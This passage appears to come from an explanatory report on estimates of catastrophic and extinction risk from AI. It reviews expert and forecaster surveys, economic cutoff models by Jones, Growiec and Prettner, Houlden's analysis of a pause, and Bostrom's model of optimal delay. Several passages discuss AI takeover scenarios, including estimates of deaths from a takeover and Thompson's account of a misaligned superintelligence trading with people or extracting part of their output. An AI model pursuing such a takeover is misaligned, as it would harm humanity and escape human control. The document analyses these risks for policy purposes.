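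Its main advantage is that readers can see where they disagree and where a policy might help. If safety research lowered the third probability from 40 to 30 percent, the total would fall from 5.1 to 3.9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with "conditional trees", a related method that links AI risk to earlier events. Those events could show, long before 2070, whether a forecaster is on the right track.

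### Statements by insiders

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent that AI could kill all humans (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the time frame as the next decade and reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no time frame in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

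Other statements concern different events. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). That could include disasters most people survive. According to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. An assessment cannot use that statement unless someone turns it into a number.

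Insiders may know about systems that the public hasn't seen, which is a good reason to listen to them. But each estimate is one person's opinion, and journalists are more likely to report an alarming number than a dull one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also lists estimates from well-known people in the field that range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy).

Surveying a group of concerned people reduces the dependence on any one person, but the result still depends on which group is surveyed. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk in February 2026 to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median answer was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The organizers acknowledged that people who choose to work on such risks probably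 rate them higher. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from Grace and colleagues was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The event's organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

Asking an AI doesn't provide an independent opinion either. In November 2026, Kauk put Grace and colleagues' first question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and they disagreed far less than people do. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what humans have written.

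### How the question changes the number

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. LEAP's organizers misread one of their own questions. They had asked what share of the panel would choose a scenario, but first reported the answers as the scenario's probability. They later revised the report, according to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

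The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities. The survey defined catastrophic harm as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. Forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. Even within the survey's definition, the harms differ in size. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Nobody can therefore convert the 21.5 percent into an expected loss without knowing which harm the experts had in mind.

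LEAP's median expert estimated a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The estimate for a catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of humanity by the same date was 1 to 5 percent.

Loss of control and extinction are also different outcomes. In the online discussion of the safety leaders' survey, one participant put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. The participant mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects a takeover to kill an average of half the people now living and to cause extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply that the average person has about an 18 percent chance of being killed in a takeover and that the chance of extinction is about 9 percent.

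Jones's models need the probability of death. The AI researchers' 5 percent also includes permanent disempowerment, so an analyst who uses it counts people who survive disempowerment as dead. Using only the extinction figure makes the opposite mistake, because it leaves out people who die in a partial catastrophe or lose control of their future.

Different time horizons are easier to correct for. If the hazard rate is constant, a probability p over T years implies an annual hazard of −ln(1 − p)/T. Hubinger's 10 percent in ten years becomes 0.105/10, or about 1.05 percent a year. The AI researchers' 5 percent in a hundred years becomes 0.051/100, or about 0.05 percent a year. The annual risks differ by a factor of about twenty, although the original probabilities differ only by a factor of two.

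| Estimate | Event | One-off risk | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 (lower limit) | Extinction | 10% in 10 years | 1.05% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 25% in 74 years | 0.39% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 10% in 75 years | 0.14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.05% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2% in 75 years | 0.03% |

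The conversion doesn't make the events comparable, and the hazard probably won't stay constant. If Hubinger's annual figure held for a century, the total risk would reach 65 percent, but someone who expects the next ten years to be decisive might think most of the danger will have passed after that decade. LEAP's answers for rapid progress imply a hazard of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent afterwards.

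### The change that a policy causes

A cost-benefit assessment counts only the change in risk that a policy causes, so the hypothetical safety rule would be worth $3.4 trillion whether it cut the risk from 20 percent to 19.9 percent or from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

The same high estimate of risk can support opposite conclusions about safety rules. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes people who think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Both groups might put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent, but a safety rule would achieve little if the first group is right and could remove most of the danger if the second is.

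Most estimates also include a guess about future policy. LEAP's median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If those experts expect such restrictions to work, their overall risk estimates already include the reduction, and subtracting it would count it twice. Williams's 70 percent estimate avoids this problem because it is conditional on no regulation or slowdown. To find the effect of regulation, an analyst would also need Williams's estimate of the risk with regulation.

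*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to supplying both numbers. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to compare business as usual with a world in which governments and organizations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. With those measures, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6 to 7 percent for competition between developers. Reductions that large would justify very expensive policies. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and an analyst can't estimate what they would cost.

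In LEAP's two scenarios, experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses faster and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. This gap may overstate how much a law slowing AI down would reduce the risk. The experts were judging worlds in which progress happens to be slow, perhaps because the technology is harder than people thought. If a law held back AI that companies already knew how to build, the danger might return when the law expired or when another country ignored it.

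In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities. A rule that kept those capabilities out of reach could therefore reduce the annual risk by at most 1.2 percentage points, and only if the rule worked perfectly and the capabilities would otherwise have arrived.

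Surveys are a poor tool for measuring the effect of a single rule. People often answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent, and in Grace and colleagues' survey a change of wording moved the median by five percentage points. A rule worth trillions of dollars may change the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for such surveys to detect. Researchers also can't check the answers against experience, as they can by comparing road deaths before and after a seat-belt law.

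### Whether to use such numbers at all

Critics can argue that these probabilities are too poorly grounded for policy. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, but nobody can do that for human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, individual estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, according to a calculation in the discussion of the safety leaders' survey. Almost any safety rule would fail a cost-benefit test at the lower figure and pass at the higher one. An official could therefore largely determine the result by choosing which expert to rely on, and the calculation would only make that choice look scientific.

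The usual reply is that leaving the number out amounts to using zero, because a danger with no number adds nothing to the total of costs and benefits. Zero is also an extreme estimate, which only seven of the tournament's forecasters gave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody can know the objective probability, but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still important for setting priorities. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are judgments too, so an assessment that accepts them but rejects estimates of catastrophe is biased toward going ahead.

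This reply is a good argument against a probability of zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 0.1 percent and 10 percent. Officials also don't have to base a decision entirely on one total. They can compare the risk with the most they are willing to accept, as 111 national security professionals did in a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of those respondents, 61 percent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

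A break-even calculation needs less agreement about the probability. The invented rule costs $1.65 trillion over its ten years, and certain extinction would cost the United States $3,400 trillion at $10 million a life. The rule therefore pays for itself over that period if it lowers the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Someone who believes the risk is 1 percent should support the rule if it removes at least a twentieth of that risk, and someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure of roughly 0.3 percent should support it if it removes about a sixth. Those two could easily agree on the rule, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject it however well it worked.

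## How much catastrophic risk the benefits could justify

Nobody can determine the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely, but we can ask how high it could be before the benefits stopped being worth the risk. Jones did this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper from November 2023. In its models, a single planner wants to maximize everyone's expected utility, and AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year if it worked but might kill everyone. The planner chooses how long to run the AI in the first model and whether to launch it at all in the second.

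### How long to run a dangerous AI

Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ is the annual risk. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner therefore picks the T that maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

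The population and the discount rate only multiply this expression, so they have no effect on the best T.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g × c, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

v(c*) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, about 6 in Jones's calibration. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the first year of AI adds 0.1 years of consumption and carries an expected loss of 1 percent of 6, or 0.06, so it is worth having. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and the planner stops using AI when v(c) reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.1, so the planner never uses AI.

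| Curvature of utility | Years of AI at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

When γ is 1, v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. When γ is 2, v(c) reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57 percent.

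Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent rates "completely made up", and with γ at 1, small changes in them greatly affect the result. The same formula justifies using AI for 6.7 years at an annual risk of 1.5 percent, and not at all above 1.67 percent. The result depends just as much on the value of life. If a year of life is worth 10.7 years of consumption, as the lower end of Viscusi's estimates implies, even a 1 percent annual risk is too high to justify using AI at all.

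A safer AI can also lead the planner to accept more total risk. At an annual risk of 0.5 percent, a planner with γ at 1 would run the AI for 140 years, until consumption had risen more than a millionfold, and would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. Such growth is so far from any experience that there is good reason to distrust the formula there. With γ at 2, the planner would stop after 11 years, at a total risk of 5.3 percent. That total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the annual risk, so the made-up rates affect the result much less with γ at 2 than with γ at 1.

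### The cutoff for a single launch

The second model doesn't need an annual risk. The planner either launches the AI, facing a one-off risk δ, or never launches it. Launching is better if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), where U is the total utility of everyone's future. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling of 7 a year. The planner marks down the future by 2 percent a year, half because of discounting (after allowing for births) and half because 1 percent of people die each year. At that rate, 7 a year forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. People's utility is always somewhat below the ceiling, but the gap shrinks as they get richer. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, the gap lowers that value by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. With growth of 10 percent, the gap lowers it by 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, to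 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

Jones repeats this for an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and for one that also halves the death rate.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

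If γ is 2 or 3, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk the benefits could justify. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth would be about as valuable as a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite. This is partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner. If consumption never grew without AI, the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 14 percent instead of 7.

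Few economists expect 10 percent growth, so the next table applies the formula to other forecasts, keeping Jones's other assumptions unchanged and assuming no medical benefit. These figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

| Growth with AI | Cutoff if γ = 1 | Cutoff if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (about Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4.5% (Moll and Imas's baseline) | 15% | 2.9% |
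| 10% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% |

When γ is 2, the dispute between economists and AI insiders over double-digit growth has little effect on the acceptable risk, because 4.5 percent growth already justifies more than half the risk that 10 percent does. But raising growth from 4.5 to 10 percent more than doubles the acceptable risk when γ is 1.

### Why longer lives count for more than growth

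Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent means the planner discounts the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2. The ceiling of 7 a year is then worth 467 instead of 350. Even if AI added nothing to growth, lower mortality would give a cutoff of 26 percent when γ is 2, about five times the cutoff for growth alone.

Jones's explanation is that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other. Extra consumption can add only a limited amount of utility when γ is above 1, because utility then has an upper bound. Because the units match, a higher value of life barely affects the longevity result. Raising v(c) from 6 to 14 lowers the cutoff from 4.9 to 2.2 percent for growth alone, but only from 29 to 27 percent for growth and longevity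 together.

In the model, death rates halve on the day of the launch. Clinical trials make that impossible, but a delay changes the result less than one might expect. If the medical benefit arrived twenty years later, the cutoff would be about 23 percent.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the cutoff with γ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. The planner then discounts the future by 0.55 percent a year without AI and by only 0.05 percent with it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable.

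That 91 percent owes a lot to population growth. The birth rate stays the same in the model while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on this, Jones offers a simpler world in which N people are born every year, each lives for exactly LE years, and nobody discounts the future. Total welfare is then proportional to

(1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

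and the cutoff is 1 − (old lifespan/new lifespan). Doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. So large risks remain acceptable without ever-faster population growth, but the difference between 50 and 91 percent is hardly a detail.

Jones (2024) asks the same question in the version of *The AI Dilemma* published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, but the figures differ from those in the working paper. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), give the published findings as a justifiable risk of 33 percent with γ at 1, "2% or less" with γ at 2 or 3, and 25 percent if mortality halves, even with γ at 3. With γ at 2, the working paper's figures were 4.9 percent, and 29 percent if mortality halves.

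*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post that explains and extends a later draft of Jones's paper, sets out the economics behind the 25 percent. In that draft, people discount their own future at one rate and society discounts later generations at another. Suppose people discount their own lives at 1 percent and face a death rate of 1 percent. A life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate makes it 1/0.015, or about 67 years, and 1 − 50/67 is 25 percent. Lowering the social discount rate raises the value of later generations in both futures, so it no longer pushes the cutoff toward 91 percent. According to the slides, the willingness to take a large risk remains even when the social discount rate is zero.

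### What a realistic medical gain would justify

All of these longevity results treat halving the death rate as doubling life expectancy. Death rates actually rise with age, so halving them adds only about eight years. Jones's fixed-lifespan formula also works with this smaller gain, and the table applies it to several medical advances. The table's figures are calculations using that formula, not Jones's own results.

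| Medical advance | Life expectancy (from 80) | Cutoff from longevity alone |
|---|---|---|
| No more road deaths | 80.5 | 0.6% |
| A cure for cancer | 82.6 | 3% |
| Death rates fall by half | 88 | 9% |
| Death rates fall by 90% | 107 | 25% |
| Death rates fall by 99.9% | 160 | 50% |

Halving death rates, which earlier justified a 50 percent risk, now justifies 9 percent. If people also discount their own future at 1 percent a year, the justifiable risk falls to about 6 percent. Without discounting, AI would have to prevent nine in ten deaths at every age, or slow aging itself, to justify the 25 percent risk in Jones's slides.

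The formula counts whole lives in every generation. People alive today have fewer years to lose, about 40 on average, and would gain about seven if death rates halved at once. For them alone, the cutoff is about 15 percent. Jones's central comparison still holds if γ is 2 or more, in that a large medical advance justifies more risk than a large increase in growth, but perhaps two to five times as much rather than ten. If longevity justifies a 9 percent risk and growth justifies 2 to 5 percent, the two together would justify roughly 11 to 14 percent.

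Those figures fall in the middle of the range that experts dispute. The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which the benefits could justify, but the mean answer was 16 percent, which they could not. The mean is the right one to use here because expected utility in the second model is proportional to the chance of survival. A planner who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 31 percent should therefore act as if it were 16 percent. The comparison is still loose because the survey question had no time limit and covered outcomes that people might survive.

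### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the AI does, so the planner has to choose between risky growth and none. Houlden lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI. With near-logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent annual risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. This cuts the total risk the planner accepts from about 31 to 14 percent. In a similar calculation with γ at 2, the AI isn't worth starting at any discount rate from 1 to 5 percent. Including growth without AI matters less if AI brings 30 percent growth, because 2 percent is then a poor substitute.

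Houlden also asks whether a six-month pause would help if it made the AI a little safer. In this case, AI raises growth to 30 percent, and the pause lowers the AI's annual risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. At best, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, but in some other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4 percent. The pause helps only when utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause makes the larger cut in risk.

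The people most willing to gamble gain the most from a pause because they would run the AI for much longer afterwards. Under Jones's rule, a planner with γ at 1 would run this AI for 80 years and accept a 55 percent risk of extinction. Reducing the annual risk by a tenth would lower that total by almost four percentage points. A planner with γ at 2 would stop after five years, so the same safety improvement would lower the total risk by only half a point.

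Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for every year of waiting. At the 10 percent rate, five years bring an annual risk of 1 percent down to 0.6 percent, and thirteen years bring it down to 0.27 percent. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly returned a local optimum rather than the best answer overall. With the error corrected, some pause is worthwhile in more cases than the original table showed. Houlden also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people spend the time on safety research.

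The cutoff compares launching now with never launching, so a risk below the cutoff shows only that launching now is better than never launching. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate as in Jones's table, and the current risk is 20 percent. That is well below the cutoff of 29 percent, and launching now gives an expected utility of 366, compared with 325 for never launching. But if five years of safety work would halve the risk, waiting gives about 402, so an official who launched now because the risk was below the cutoff would miss the better option.

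### A far lower cutoff, and why

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. They argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over most important decisions, because people would otherwise slow growth down. Without a takeover, growth in their model stays at 1.75 percent. With one, the danger is that the AI's goals may conflict with human welfare.

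In the paper's preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but its table and summary support the larger figure.) With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001 percent, or one chance in 87,000.

Curvature explains only part of this. The paper sets utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and its tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. From that ratio, one can calculate what a year of life is worth in each case, and what the cutoff would be if it were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration.

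| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| γ = 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At US consumption levels, 430 years of consumption values one year of life at more than $20 million. Wage studies suggest a value between $250,000 and $800,000. The preferred cutoff of 0.28 percent therefore rests on a value of life that no evidence on people's choices supports, and 16 percent is a better guide to what the model's other assumptions imply. In the logarithmic case, the value of 11 is reasonable and the result is close to Jones's.

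Growiec and Prettner mainly add the possibility of delayed extinction, which might happen if an AI drifted away from initially good goals or if its side effects built up slowly. In their preferred case, the planner would accept guaranteed extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With γ at 1, 42 years would be enough, because discounting at 3 percent shrinks the value of everything after that date and the growth before it is so valuable. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the discount rate or γ = 1 rather than a reason to launch.

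They also consider a risk that rises as the economy grows. If the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 would essentially never launch. If it levels off, the planner would accept at most about 0.009 percent a year. The exact figures depend on the same extreme value of life, but the mechanism is important. In Jones's second model, growth is purely a benefit once people have survived the launch, whereas here it also makes the world more dangerous.

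The paper says little about medicine. It treats Jones's longevity result as a reduction in the background risk of human extinction, and argues that this risk is tiny compared with the danger from AI. But Jones's result concerns ordinary deaths, which happen to about 1 percent of people each year in the model. A cure for heart disease would save many lives while hardly changing the risk of human extinction, and leaving those lives out lowers the cutoff.

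### Whose cutoff counts

The cutoff differs greatly between rich and poor people. Jones points out that extra consumption is worth more to the poor, who should therefore be more willing to accept risk for growth. The paper gives no cutoffs by income, but they can be calculated from its second model. The table assumes that AI raises everyone's growth from 2 to 10 percent and has no effect on health.

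| Consumption (US average = 1) | Cutoff if γ = 1 | Cutoff if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 43% | 33% |
| Half | 39% | 10% |
| Average | 36% | 4.9% |
| Double | 34% | 2.4% |
| Ten times | 30% | 0.5% |

With γ at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept about four times as much risk as someone with double the average. The 33 percent figure in the top row shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula treats life at that income as barely better than death. Under logarithmic utility, income makes much less difference to how much risk people would accept.

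The table also assumes that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher in 2030 but labor income hardly changes. A worker who owns no shares and gets no medical benefit has no gain to weigh against the risk, so their cutoff is zero, however poor they are. The same is true for countries that don't share in the growth. Suppose only Americans, about 4 percent of humanity, got the faster growth, while extinction would kill everyone. If γ is 2 and, for simplicity, everyone starts equally rich, the cutoff for the world falls from 4.9 percent to 0.2 percent.

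No planner is weighing these interests. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make the decision, and suspect from these leaders' careers that they are unusually willing to take risks. Competition may also push them to launch when they would rather wait. Jones similarly told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". According to the slides, AI companies also don't bear the full consequences of the risks they create for everyone else. A company could therefore correctly judge that going ahead serves its own interests, even at a risk far above the planner's cutoff.

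The cutoffs also depend on the assumption that a failed launch kills everyone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) objects that in models like Jones's, a superintelligence with the wrong goals harms people by assumption, with no account of what it would gain. An AI that wants resources might do better by trading with people, or by taking only part of what they produce so that they keep producing. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI's territory, and the AI cares little about the future.

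This argument is mostly about how likely extinction is, which doesn't affect the cutoff. But the cutoff does change if some people survive. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 percent. If a takeover instead killed half of humanity and left the survivors no worse off than they would have been without AI, the acceptable risk of a takeover would be 9.3 percent. It would move back toward 4.9 percent if the survivors lost control of their future and lived much worse lives, and would fall below 4.9 percent if their lives became worse than death.

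## Whether and how long to delay

Society can launch AI later, once safety research has made it less dangerous, rather than now or never as in Jones's cutoffs. In the meantime, people keep dying of other causes, and growth and medical progress arrive later than they could have. Whether delay is worth these losses depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes AI.

### What a year of delay costs

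According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If a safe superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it launched, delaying it by a year would cause 62 million deaths. But lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would avoid 82 million expected deaths, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered that risk by 0.76 percentage points.

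Few people expect AI to end all deaths at once. If it only halved death rates, a year's delay would lead to 31 million more deaths, and would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points. Unless the new treatments also made old people young, counting years of life instead of lives would lower the break-even figure further, because most of those who died would be old.

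Because new treatments need clinical trials first, most of the extra deaths would come years after the pause had ended.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose a planner can launch AI after t years, at a one-off risk P(t) that falls as safety research progresses. People alive today gain from AI only if they live until the launch and the launch goes well. If their death rate is a constant m, the chance of both is

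e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate m and raises the second. The product is largest when the two effects cancel out, which happens when

−P′(t)/(1 − P(t)) = m

The left side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch. The planner should wait while this gain exceeds the background death rate and launch once it no longer does. The rule leaves out the value of the years people live before the launch, but this omission matters little if a safe launch would give them centuries more life.

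If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it drops to 18 percent in the first year, and the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 percent. The proportional gain is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5 percent. If 1 person in 40 dies each year, the death rate is also 2.5 percent, so waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 20 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the same rate of progress would yield a gain of 0.05/0.50, or 10 percent, so the planner should wait. At a risk of 10 percent, the gain would be only 1.1 percent, so the planner should launch.

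The rule is to launch when the risk reaches a set level, whatever the risk was at the start. Each year the risk gets closer to that level, so the remaining wait gets shorter. This answers one reader's worry, in the discussion below Bostrom's paper, that a planner who repeated the calculation every year would postpone the launch forever.

The death rate of 1 in 40 comes from Bostrom's assumption that people have 40 years left on average and that their death rate never changes. It is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76 percent, because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. With the actual rate, the planner in the example would wait about eleven years instead of eight months, and would launch at a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years. But for a delay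 of a year or two, the 1 in 40 rate overstates the deaths from waiting by a factor of more than three.

The rule's result also varies from person to person. A frail person with a 10 percent chance of dying this year loses by waiting for a 2.5 percent gain in safety, while a healthy 30-year-old benefits. Bostrom argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

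### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The comparison takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On Bostrom's estimates, they have about 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives people a longer life on average than never launching when

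(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97 percent figure assumes that a safe launch is certain to bring the 1,400 years. If the chance is only 10 percent, and people otherwise gain eight years, the threshold falls to 78 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, it falls to 35 percent.

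Bostrom's planner can also wait. The table shows how long the planner waits if the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. The second column, calculated from the same model, gives the risk at launch, after any wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch after waiting | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
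| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, the planner soon has a safe system, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. (One entry in Bostrom's own table is wrong. It gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, but a reader who reran the model found that it should be about 31.)

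Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. The table follows two cases as each is added to the ones before it.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | No wait |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait |
| Risk aversion over years of life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

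Discounting has such a large effect because it removes most of the value of a very long life. At 3 percent, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 years, and 40 years count as 18. The threshold for launching now instead of never therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 72 percent.

Risk aversion over years of life means that a person values the first extra decade more than the hundredth. Bostrom's main case uses a curvature of 0.26, which isn't comparable with γ in Jones's models because γ applies to consumption. With a curvature of 0.26, doubling someone's years of life makes their life 1.67 times as valuable, so they would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double them. Bostrom thinks few people would take that bet at 50 percent. Many would surely refuse it at 40 percent too, which suggests that the curvature should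 be higher and the waits longer.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one version of his model, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is built, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years and 2 percent a year after that.

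The first 16 months of such a pause remove almost half of the risk, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is therefore short. It lasts 16 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, less than four months if it starts at 5 percent, and just over six years if it starts at 80 percent.

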